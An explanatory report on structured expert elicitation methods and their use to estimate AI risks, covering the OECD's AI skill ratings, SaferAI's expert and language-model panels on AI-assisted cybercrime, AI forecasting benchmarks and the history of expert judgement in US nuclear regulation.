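Critics worry that discussion spreads mistakes. Suppose each of eight experts has an error with a private part of variance 1 and a shared part of variance 0.25. The variance of their average is 1/8 + 0.25, or about 0.38. Discussion then corrects many private mistakes but also persuades everyone of one bad argument, so both variances become 0.5. Each expert is now more accurate, with an error variance of 1 instead of 1.25, but their average is less accurate, because its variance has risen to 0.5/8 + 0.5, or about 0.56.

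A count of how many individuals improved, like the one in the repliCATS pilot, therefore cannot show that discussion helps a group. The Great Barrier Reef study is better evidence because it scored the groups too. The groups' median error fell by about 16% after discussion, almost the same as the 17% fall for individuals, so there was no sign that shared mistakes had cancelled out the benefit. Defenders of IDEA argue more generally that better information and fewer misreadings justify some extra similarity between answers. That seems right for misreadings, but it is less convincing for questions like the long-run risk from AI, where a persuasive but mistaken argument might go uncorrected for decades.

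A dominant member could also sway the group. In the repliCATS pilot, one participant found it "really influential" that a colleague had often seen the same pattern in her own data. Another raised an estimate because others knew more about the subject. Deferring to others may have been sensible, since participants who rated their expertise lowest improved the most.

However, the best judges do not always have the most influence. Participants in the reef study nominated men as experts 85 times and women 37 times. But the men's 80% ranges contained the truth only 61% of the time, compared with 81% for the women, whose ranges were somewhat wider. A group that listens most to the people it regards as experts may therefore give extra influence to overconfident members.

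IDEA guards against groupthink by keeping estimates anonymous and having experts answer privately after the discussion. This works best when the discussion is in writing, as in the reef study, where members used code names, because in a face-to-face meeting everyone knows who is speaking and how sure they sound. Hemming and colleagues found little evidence of groupthink, and their participants seemed more prone to the opposite error of sticking to their first answers.

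Small panels are also sensitive to each person's answer, which counts for a fifth of the average in a group of five. Dropouts can make panels this small. Eighteen of the 76 reef participants withdrew after the first round, which reduced groups of nine or ten to between five and nine. Hemming and colleagues recommend recruiting 10 to 12 people to allow for dropouts.

They also point out that small groups were accurate enough. Combining the judgements of all 58 remaining participants gave an error of 0.029, no better than the 0.027 of a typical small group. This suggests that most of the remaining error was shared across participants. Recruiting people with different backgrounds might reduce it, but Fraser and colleagues could not consistently achieve this diversity in repliCATS, partly because many participants chose which claims to assess.

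### Delphi and the Sheffield method

IDEA is a modified form of Delphi, a method in which experts traditionally never talk directly. Delphi originally aimed for consensus, though many organisers no longer require it, and most Delphi studies ask for single figures instead of ranges. Answers often converge from round to round, but they do not necessarily become more accurate.

The Sheffield method, also known as SHELF, gives discussion a much larger role. Experts first make private judgements, then meet to agree on one probability distribution for the group. They do not all have to believe it, because the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after hearing the discussion. Experts effectively weight one another by how persuasive they find each other's arguments.

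ISPOR (2024), a professional society for health economics, compares these methods with the classical model on how much experts interact and how their answers are combined.

| Method | Contact between experts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Little beyond training and briefing | Average weighted by scores on seed questions |
| Delphi | Anonymous, through a facilitator | Summary of the last round, or a consensus |
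| Sheffield | Open discussion | One distribution agreed by the group |
| IDEA | Discussion of anonymous estimates | Average of private second estimates |

The Sheffield method can take account of things that an average ignores, such as when the whole group realises that one expert has much better evidence than the rest. But an outsider cannot recalculate the result from the individual answers, and the need to agree exposes the group to overconfidence and pressure to conform. Fraser and colleagues similarly complain that peer review requiring agreement can end in "consensus by fatigue". IDEA avoids this because it stops after the second round whether or not the experts agree.

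An average can also hide an important disagreement. After the Forecasting Research Institute's debate about AI risk, the two groups still had medians of 0.12% and 20%. A Sheffield facilitator would have had to get them to agree on one distribution. IDEA would have averaged their estimates to roughly 10%, which represents neither group's view.

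## Structured expert panels on AI, from the OECD to SaferAI

In 2016, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, began using expert panels to assess AI so that it could tell education and employment ministries how machines compared with workers. SaferAI, a research organisation, later used the IDEA protocol to estimate how much AI could add to the damage from cybercrime. Both struggled to recruit enough experts and to get them all to answer the same question.

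### The OECD's ratings

In its 2016 pilot, the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the questions in its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests abilities such as literacy and numeracy. It concluded that only 13% of workers used these skills daily at a level clearly above that of computers.

Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the project gathered these judgements. The pilot panel met for two days and answered yes, no or maybe to each of 113 questions, assuming a team had a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques. In 2021 the OECD switched to a modified Delphi study. Experts rated the questions separately online, then discussed the group's ratings in a three-hour video meeting. They could revise their ratings afterwards, but none did. Many had already said in the meeting how they would change their answers, so the organisers had to interpret the ratings alongside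 the discussion.

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* reports that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. The OECD's experts also expected AI to solve the literacy and numeracy tests completely by 2026, a forecast that anyone with the test questions can now check.

The experts' ratings varied considerably. Between 2016 and 2021, agreement improved on literacy but not on numeracy. But in discussion, the experts mostly agreed about what AI could do. Some rated whether a system could answer the particular questions, while others treated the questions as samples of a much broader ability. Specialists in language also did not always know about recent progress in computer vision. Clearer instructions helped, but Baret and colleagues never got adequate agreement on the numbers.

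Recruiting a larger panel was also difficult. The project contacted 170 experienced computer scientists about rating AI on a school science test, and 18 completed the survey. Among those who had shown interest, more than half of those offered €800 completed it, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship.

The project then shifted to direct measures such as benchmarks and competitions, which the experts had already been citing to justify their ratings. In June 2025 the OECD released indicators that rate AI on five levels for each of nine human abilities. Experts still have to decide which test results justify which level, but outsiders can look up the results.

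Researchers can test what an AI model can do today, but no benchmark measures how many criminals will use it or how much damage they will cause. SaferAI therefore gave its experts benchmark results as a starting point and asked them to estimate the rest.

### A pilot with two answers

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) first tried this on a single step of a cyberattack, the creation of malicious software. They chose five problems from the benchmark Cybench, which the fastest human teams had solved in between seven minutes and five and a half hours. For each problem, they asked experts to suppose that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with that model was to succeed at this step. The experts knew that professional forecasters had put the chance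 without AI at 25%.

Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two of the seven because they had misunderstood what they were estimating. The remaining answers implied that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

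This range is wide mainly because the experts worked in two separate discussion groups, which reached different conclusions. The table gives the individual estimates for the second-hardest problem.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model this capable would help them a lot. Group B thought that contest problems were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks. Discussion brought estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the groups' averages from 18 to 25 percentage points, mostly because one person in Group A moved from 40% to 55%. With so few people this could easily be chance, but it illustrates the worry that discussion makes errors more alike. An organiser who had run only Group B would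 have seen two experts agree exactly and might have taken this as a sign of accuracy.

Discussion was also useful. One participant lowered their probability for the easiest problem from 75% to 30% after hearing the others, probably because they had initially misread the question.

The design may have introduced anchoring in two ways. After discussion, all the estimates for the easiest problem were between 25.5% and 30%, close to the 25% the experts had been given. This is reasonable if the 25% is right, since a model that can solve only a seven-minute problem should add little, but an error in that figure would carry over into every answer. Some participants also felt drawn to raise their estimate with each problem because the problems came in order of difficulty. A model that can solve harder problems should be at least as useful to a criminal, but the order doesn't show how much more useful.

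### From attackers to damage

SaferAI published a much larger study in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from simple email fraud to espionage by states. They split the risk from each into four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

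Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the damage roughly doubles, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. Likewise, an expert who overestimates every factor by 20% will overestimate the total by a factor of about two.

An attack consists of several steps and fails if any of them fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Five steps that each succeed 80% of the time give an overall chance of 33% (0.8⁵). If AI raises each to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%. So even if a benchmark result suggests only a small improvement at each step, the overall improvement can be large.

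Murray and colleagues first used incident reports and other historical data to estimate every factor for a world in which criminals get no significant help from AI. A cybersecurity specialist then reviewed each set of figures. Reviewers who see a finished estimate may anchor on it, so SaferAI tested one of them by secretly falsifying three of the 12 probabilities it sent him, along with the reasons given for them (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and three figures, and a smaller error would have been harder to notice.

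To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers matched each factor to Cybench or to BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. They picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For every task, experts imagined a model that could reliably solve it and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. They then estimated the factor's value if criminals had full access to that model. Anyone can later look up a new model's benchmark score and find the corresponding risk estimate without convening another panel.

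### Nine experts and fifty estimates

Human experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on small businesses by a criminal group of moderate ability. SaferAI used language models as simulated experts for the other eight. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the human panel, and nine accepted. Those who accepted may not be typical of the 43, since people who think AI matters for cybercrime, or who believe in putting numbers on such risks, have more reason to take part.

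One scenario could take an expert up to a month of part-time work. Ten factors with five benchmark tasks each required 50 estimates, and each estimate consisted of the four numbers IDEA requires and a written reason. That is 200 numbers per expert in each of two rounds. Between the rounds, superforecasters ran an online workshop to question the experts' reasoning.

To limit the workload, SaferAI did not ask how AI would affect steps that criminals already complete at least 85% of the time. The success rate of such a step can rise by a factor of at most 1.18 (1/0.85). But raising three such steps from 85% to 100% would multiply the chance of a successful attack by 1.63, so leaving them out could noticeably understate the effect of AI.

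SaferAI combined the answers by running a simulation many times. Each run picked one of the nine experts at random, with equal probability, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values together. This method weights the experts equally and averages their probabilities, as Cooke recommends, rather than the ends of their ranges.

Using one expert's answers for the whole calculation also avoids mixing different experts' views. Suppose one expert expects AI to double all four factors, which multiplies the risk by 16, and another expects no change. The average of the two is 8.5. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only about 5 (1.5⁴).

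Within one expert's answers, however, the simulation draws each factor independently, which assumes that the expert's errors are unrelated. An expert who underestimates how much AI helps with one step will probably underestimate its help with the next. If ten factors are equally uncertain, the total is about three times as uncertain (on a logarithmic scale) when the errors are perfectly correlated as when they are independent. The simulation could therefore produce too narrow a range for the total even if every expert was well calibrated on each factor.

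### How the experts disagreed

Murray and colleagues had no correct answers to check against, so they compared the experts with one another. An expert who is far from the rest of the group, and considers the others equally well informed, has a reason to give a wider range. The researchers therefore calculated, for each expert, the rank correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far their best guesses were from the group's mean. A value of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges were always wider where the expert was further from the group, and a value of 0 would mean there was no such tendency. The values ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

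As Murray and colleagues point out, this score does not measure calibration, because the whole group could be far from the truth. If eight experts say 30%, a ninth says 60% and the true figure is 60%, the ninth was right to be confident but gets a lower score for it.

Rank correlation also depends only on which ranges are wider than others, not on how wide they are. An expert could make every range ten times narrower and keep the same score, although the truth would then fall outside the ranges much more often. Someone with a score of 0.8 could therefore be badly overconfident. Murray and colleagues suggest that the low scorers may be systematically overconfident or underconfident, but the scores do not show which, and a low score could also reflect a well-founded disagreement with the group.

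The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Part of the reason is that a 50% chance of success can at most double, while the number of attackers could grow tenfold. But the experts may also have known less about these quantities. The number of people who turn to ransomware depends on profits and the risk of arrest as well as on technology, so criminologists or police investigators might have been useful on the panel.

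The combined forecast of total damage was very lopsided. A minority of very high simulated values raised the mean above at least three-quarters of all the values, so the mean alone would mislead readers about what the panel considered likely.

Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value one-third of the stated figure for a world without AI, which would mean that AI made criminals much less effective. Murray and colleagues suspect that this expert overlooked the figure. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to one factor, as if it made no difference whether a model could solve the easiest or the hardest. Either expert could have had a reason, but tiredness is also plausible after dozens of similar questions. Each of the nine experts on the panel counts for 11% of the result.

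The estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be closer to real attacks, or its five tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty. The experts also saw all five tasks at once, which could have encouraged them to give steadily rising answers. SaferAI could test this by showing some experts a single task each and comparing their answers with those of experts who see all five.

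### What was missing

Baret and colleagues describe seed questions as a normal part of IDEA. SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises for practice, but it did not score the experts on seed questions or weight their estimates by such scores, so nobody knows which of the nine, if any, were good at this kind of estimate.

Organisers have practical reasons to leave out seed questions. Two of Baret's co-authors are Gene Rowe and Fergus Bolger, the critics of performance weights whom Cooke answered, and they warn in their chapter that such weights are hard to validate and may alienate experts. An organiser who has persuaded nine people out of 43 to give up a month's spare time will not want to tell most of them that their answers will get no weight. But ten seed questions would have added only a tenth to the 100 estimates each expert made over the two rounds. SaferAI could also have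 kept the equal weights and published the scores anonymously, so that readers could see whether the panel was overconfident.

The study also had no known outcome for any of its target questions. No data link a benchmark score to the success of real criminals, and SaferAI advises against using its exact figures for decisions. Some of its predictions should be testable, though. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues say one of their models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. But AI and cybercrime are both changing quickly, so a rise in attacks could have other causes.

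Murray and colleagues would also like to publish predictions before controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI. Such trials would test predictions much more cleanly, but only predictions of how often attackers succeed. They cannot measure how many people will become criminals or how much they will steal, which are the quantities the experts disagreed on most.

### A workshop on open problems

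*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Three of the writers had worked on SaferAI's cybercrime study, so the report is partly a critique by people who use the method.

Participants thought meaningful estimates required people who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, and that such people were very rare. They expected this knowledge to become more common. Some suggested that superforecasters could replace part of the panel, but others doubted that generalists could judge how much a model helps with one technical step of an attack.

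Jackson and colleagues describe elicitation as partly a "compensatory mechanism" for weak tests of AI systems. Experts use judgement to fill the gap between benchmark scores and real attacks, but they need good test results to base that judgement on. SaferAI's two pilot groups disagreed about whether contest problems reveal anything about real attacks. A better procedure for combining opinions would not have settled this, but a trial with realistic tasks could provide evidence.

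More detailed models may not solve the problem either. A model with five factors has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten factors has 45. Experts would have to estimate those relationships too, with even less evidence. Workshop participants worried that the extra detail would give a false impression of accuracy. They also noted that any set of scenarios omits some ways of causing harm, so the total may be closer to a lower limit than to a best estimate.

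Jackson and colleagues see more promise in comparing several simple models built on different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage from cybercrime but both indicate that one safeguard prevents more of it than another. A company choosing between safeguards could use that result. It would be less useful to a regulator who must decide whether the total risk is below a fixed limit, or to anyone who suspects that the models share a mistake.

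## Panels of language models in place of human experts

SaferAI used language models to play the experts in eight of its nine cybercrime scenarios. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested this idea more thoroughly in *Scalable Delphi*, using models in every role of a Delphi study. Fritz had also worked on SaferAI's study. They put SaferAI's questions to two panels of models, and each panel finished in about 11 minutes. One cost $11 and the other $76.

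### The procedure

Lorenz and Fritz give one model descriptions of five experts to play. Their cybersecurity panel has a defensive specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert receives the question and the same evidence, then gives an estimate and written reasons without seeing the other answers. The model also acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, without recommending a value. The simulated experts then confirm or revise their answers, and the average of their final answers is the panel's estimate.

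People remember their earlier answers and may anchor on them, but a model can answer each time without seeing its earlier answers. Organisers can therefore repeat a question with one piece of evidence removed to see how much the model's estimate depended on that evidence.

### Tests with known answers

No one knows the true values of the quantities such a panel is meant to estimate, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on published benchmark scores. They took a table of AI systems' scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, hid one score and asked the panel to estimate it from the rest. Across three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with the true scores. The average error on Cybench was also small, at about 5 percentage points. The correlations alone could not show this, because estimates that were always 20 points too high could also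 correlate strongly with the true scores.

Both models could have seen some Cybench results during training, so Lorenz and Fritz also asked the models for the scores without showing them the table. The average errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, which suggests that memory alone does not explain the good results.

The estimates also improved with more information. On Cybench, the correlation was close to zero or negative when the panels received only anonymous numbers, and above 0.85 when they also received the names and descriptions of the AI systems and the benchmark.

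A panel may revise its estimate in response to new evidence but change it by the wrong amount. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the 2018 ice-sheet study with a GPT-5.1 panel, then added a few years of later observations, in which ice loss had stayed very close to its earlier trend. The panel's median estimate of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2300, under high warming, fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A few years so close to the trend seem a weak reason to cut a forecast for 2300 by a fifth, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change was right.

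### Agreement with human experts

In SaferAI's pilot, the two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by only 5.0 points, so they must have differed from Group B's by at least 11.6 (16.6 − 5.0). Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 12.8 points. Being close to one group is weak evidence of accuracy, because the groups had three and two members and nobody knows which was right.

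With SaferAI's larger panel, the models' estimates of probabilities were close to the human medians, but their estimates of quantities were sometimes very different. The table shows the final medians for an AI model that can solve the hardest benchmark task.

| | Starting figure without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

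Multiplying the two rows gives roughly 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus 4.1. The choice of model changes the estimated number of attempts by a factor of about 19. The written reasons don't help to decide between the models, because the two panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and market saturation equally often.

SaferAI made its own comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which simulated five experts in a single round. Murray and colleagues found that the model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The simulated experts' estimates also varied less than the human experts'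 did.

Murray and colleagues think the model resembled the more conservative human experts, so SaferAI's results for the other eight scenarios may be too low. However, Opus 4.1 gave much higher figures than the human panel, so language models do not always give low estimates.

Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes rated a more capable AI as less helpful to attackers. Murray and colleagues suggest that it may have focused on how relevant the hardest task the AI could solve was to the attack, or that its judgement of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than SaferAI's ranking. Neither explanation removes the contradiction, because Sonnet 4.5 was told in the prompt that the AI could solve that task and every task ranked below it. The human experts were more consistent, perhaps because they saw all five tasks together.

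### Anchoring and overconfidence

A number in the briefing can mislead a panel of models, as happened with one of SaferAI's questions. The briefing stated that 30% of victims paid a ransom, and that the average payment among them was $550,000. SaferAI wanted the average among victims who paid, but the question could also mean the average over all successful attacks, which is $165,000 (30% × $550,000). Lorenz and Fritz ran two panels, and in each, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000, whereas the human experts had started from $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, all the simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

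This is closer to a misreading than to anchoring bias, since the lower figure was a defensible answer to the original question. But the second round made the problem worse for Opus 4.1. The one simulated expert that had used $550,000 lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that it was unusually high. Discussion is supposed to correct misreadings, as it did in the Great Barrier Reef study, but here it removed the only estimate based on the intended reading. Readers would not have found the misreading in the published reasons, because the $165,000 calculation appeared only in Opus 4.1's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer.

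A proper test for anchoring would vary only the starting number, which neither study did. Organisers could easily run this test with models. They could set criminals' success rate without AI at 25% in half of the runs and 35% in the other half, then compare the estimated increases.

The evidence of overconfidence is clearer. In two of SaferAI's scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI *reduced* the total risk. This was partly because Sonnet 4.5 predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But it also gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the historical figures supported, even though it had been given the wider ranges.

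Narrow ranges can lower an average without changing the best guess. For quantities such as the damage per attack, SaferAI calculates the average as (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6. If the historical values run from 0 to 100 and 10 is the most likely, the average is (0 + 40 + 100) / 6, or about 23. If a simulated expert also guesses 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The estimate drops by more than half because the range leaves out rare, very damaging attacks.

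### Five copies of one model

Averaging removes only the errors that panel members do not share, and copies of one model probably share most of theirs. Lorenz and Fritz found that, on SaferAI's questions, different simulated experts run on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same simulated expert run on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the mediator's summary, the difference between experts shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

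The descriptions of the experts therefore affect the estimates less than the choice of model does. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical superforecasters, the panel's average changed by only 2 to 3 points. Agreement to within half a point among five such "experts" is closer to one person answering five times, though a reader could easily mistake it for strong evidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between models.

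Using models from several developers should help, but the models can still make the same mistake. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 both estimated about 65 millimetres of sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming, roughly half the human experts' median of 120, so either the two models or the human experts shared an error.

### How well AI forecasts world events

AI systems have a longer record on ordinary forecasting questions, and by 2026 the best were about as accurate as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. The result does not prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally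 accurate. The Institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, so it also had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

Metaculus compares people and AI systems more directly. In its *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still ranked above every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points, so adding models to a panel does not help if most of them forecast poorly.

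The main objections to ForecastBench come from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that they do better in teams. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that they had to answer many questions in little time, and that the benchmark has only yes-or-no questions. A third Good Judgment piece, *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, calls for people and AI to answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus already does something similar, but Good Judgment does not regard Metaculus's professional forecasters as superforecasters.

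These are good reasons to doubt that AI matches superforecasters at their best. They matter less to the choice facing an organisation like SaferAI, which could get only nine specialists and had no record of how well any of them forecast.

Good Judgment also objects that some systems can copy market prices, and this objection matters more for AI risk. ForecastBench gave some systems the current prices from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5 mostly copied them, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price they were shown. Those forecasters included the superforecasters' median, so this is no evidence that people are better. But a system that does well by following market prices would lose that advantage on questions without a market, such as how much damage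 an unprecedented cyberattack would do.

### Conditional questions and rare disasters

SaferAI asks a conditional question, what would happen if criminals had a certain AI model, whereas most forecasting contests are about whether something will happen. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

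SaferAI also needs to know what the AI *causes*. Criminal groups that use advanced AI may succeed more often partly because they are already richer and more skilled. A correct conditional forecast would include the effect of that advantage, but an estimate of uplift should leave it out. Researchers can seldom separate the AI's effect from the groups' existing advantages using real events, so the Institute is using a strategy game, *Freeciv*, in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

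Long-term questions may also require different habits. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of assuming that change will be slower than one first expects, which works well for short-term forecasts but may fail over longer periods. AI systems seem to have made this mistake about AI. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. One miss is weak evidence, but Todd found that superforecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and models that forecast like them may do the same.

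Benchmark scores are also almost useless for measuring skill with very small probabilities. ForecastBench bases its scores on the Brier score, which an error raises, on average, by the square of the difference between the forecast and the true probability. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a system forecasts 0.1%, the error adds 0.009², or 0.000081. Forecasting 50.9% when the true chance is 50% adds the same amount. A system could therefore understate every rare disaster's probability tenfold and still rank near the top.

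### A developer's model as the judge

SaferAI used an Anthropic model to estimate the dangers of AI, and Lorenz and Fritz mainly used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies have a stake in the estimates, and they decide how to train their models to discuss AI risk. A company could lower its models' estimates deliberately, or accidentally while training them to sound measured.

The results so far do not suggest a consistent bias in the developer's favour. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 gave lower figures than the human experts for the quantities in SaferAI's model, but Anthropic's Opus 4.1 gave much higher ones. The two studies used different prompts, so they cannot isolate the effect of training.

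An outside evaluator could avoid some of the conflict of interest by running a model that anyone can download, which the developer cannot change between assessments. Lorenz and Fritz tested three such models on their benchmark, and two of them, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. Their makers are also AI developers, but they have less of a stake in whether a competitor's model looks safe.

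Cheap panels also make it easier to choose a convenient answer. At $11 a run, a company could try 20 versions of a prompt for $220 and publish only the lowest estimate. Doing the same with human experts would be almost impossible. Fixing the model, the prompt and the number of runs in advance would prevent this, if someone outside the company could check.

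## What nuclear regulators require of expert judgement and what AI rules require

American nuclear regulators already expect organisers of an expert panel to follow a set procedure and let outsiders check it. Like AI developers, reactor engineers have to estimate the chance of disasters that have rarely or never happened. The rules grew out of criticism of a 1975 study that understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

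### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited the engineer Norman Rasmussen to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident. As Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to calculate and combine the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures.

His team used fault trees, which start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose coolant stops flowing only if two valves fail, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. The chance that both fail is one in a million if the failures are independent, but much higher if a single fire could disable both. Where the team lacked failure data, it relied on engineers' judgement.

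The work took three years and cost $3 million. Some officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over as regulator in 1975. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, give or take a factor of five.

There was too little operating experience to test this estimate. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true chance were 1 in 100 per reactor-year, a record that good would occur about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The record could therefore rule out only risks about 200 or more times higher than the estimate.

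The team asked experts for a best guess before limits, the order that Yudkowsky blames for anchoring. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, objected that in experiments, ranges meant to have a 98% chance of containing the true value had missed it 20% to 50% of the time. This is good evidence against the procedure, but it does not show how often the study's own ranges missed.

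Slovic and colleagues had also found that people gave too little weight to causes left out of a fault tree, which looks like availability bias. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked what share of failures each branch caused. Some saw a tree with half the named branches missing. Their estimate for "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47% to cover the missing branches, but it only doubled. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly.

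### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, who included past critics and defenders of the study. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were "certain that the error bands are understated" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*).

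Their most damaging example concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when a single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion tries (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred affects all the rods, the figure is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The team took the geometric mean of these two extremes:

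√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the method "boggles the mind". They preferred a later analysis by NRC staff, which used a real failure found during a test in Germany. That analysis put the chance of the shutdown system failing when needed at four to five times the study's figure.

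The reviewers accepted expert judgement in principle. They considered subjective probabilities necessary, provided that analysts labelled them and stated their limits, and they pointed out that racetrack odds match results remarkably well. They worried more about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. When data were too sparse, they preferred upper and lower bounds to a single number. They also complained that outsiders could hardly follow the calculations and that the summary, the part most people read, played down the uncertainty.

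The NRC accepted the findings and told its staff to use such methods with caution, which one official remembered as having "a chilling effect". Two months later, in March 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

The accident did not refute the study. Lewis and colleagues had cited 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt over that period was about 3%. At the upper end of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it was about 15%. The electricity industry's research institute also defended the numbers in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which argues that they were probably too pessimistic, and too optimistic by a factor of four at most.

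The study was more useful for ranking dangers. It had identified small leaks and human error as important, and the reviewers complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities accordingly. Both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening.

### From NUREG-1150 to the earthquake panels

The NRC used expert panels again in NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, call the study the first attempt to structure the whole elicitation process. The study's principles included choosing experts with diverse opinions, training them to reduce bias and documenting the findings clearly, according to *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989).

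In the 1980s, two large studies, one for the NRC and one for the electricity industry, used expert panels to assess earthquake hazards and reached very different results for some of the same reactor sites. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) investigated and concluded in 1997 that many of the pitfalls in such studies were procedural, not scientific.

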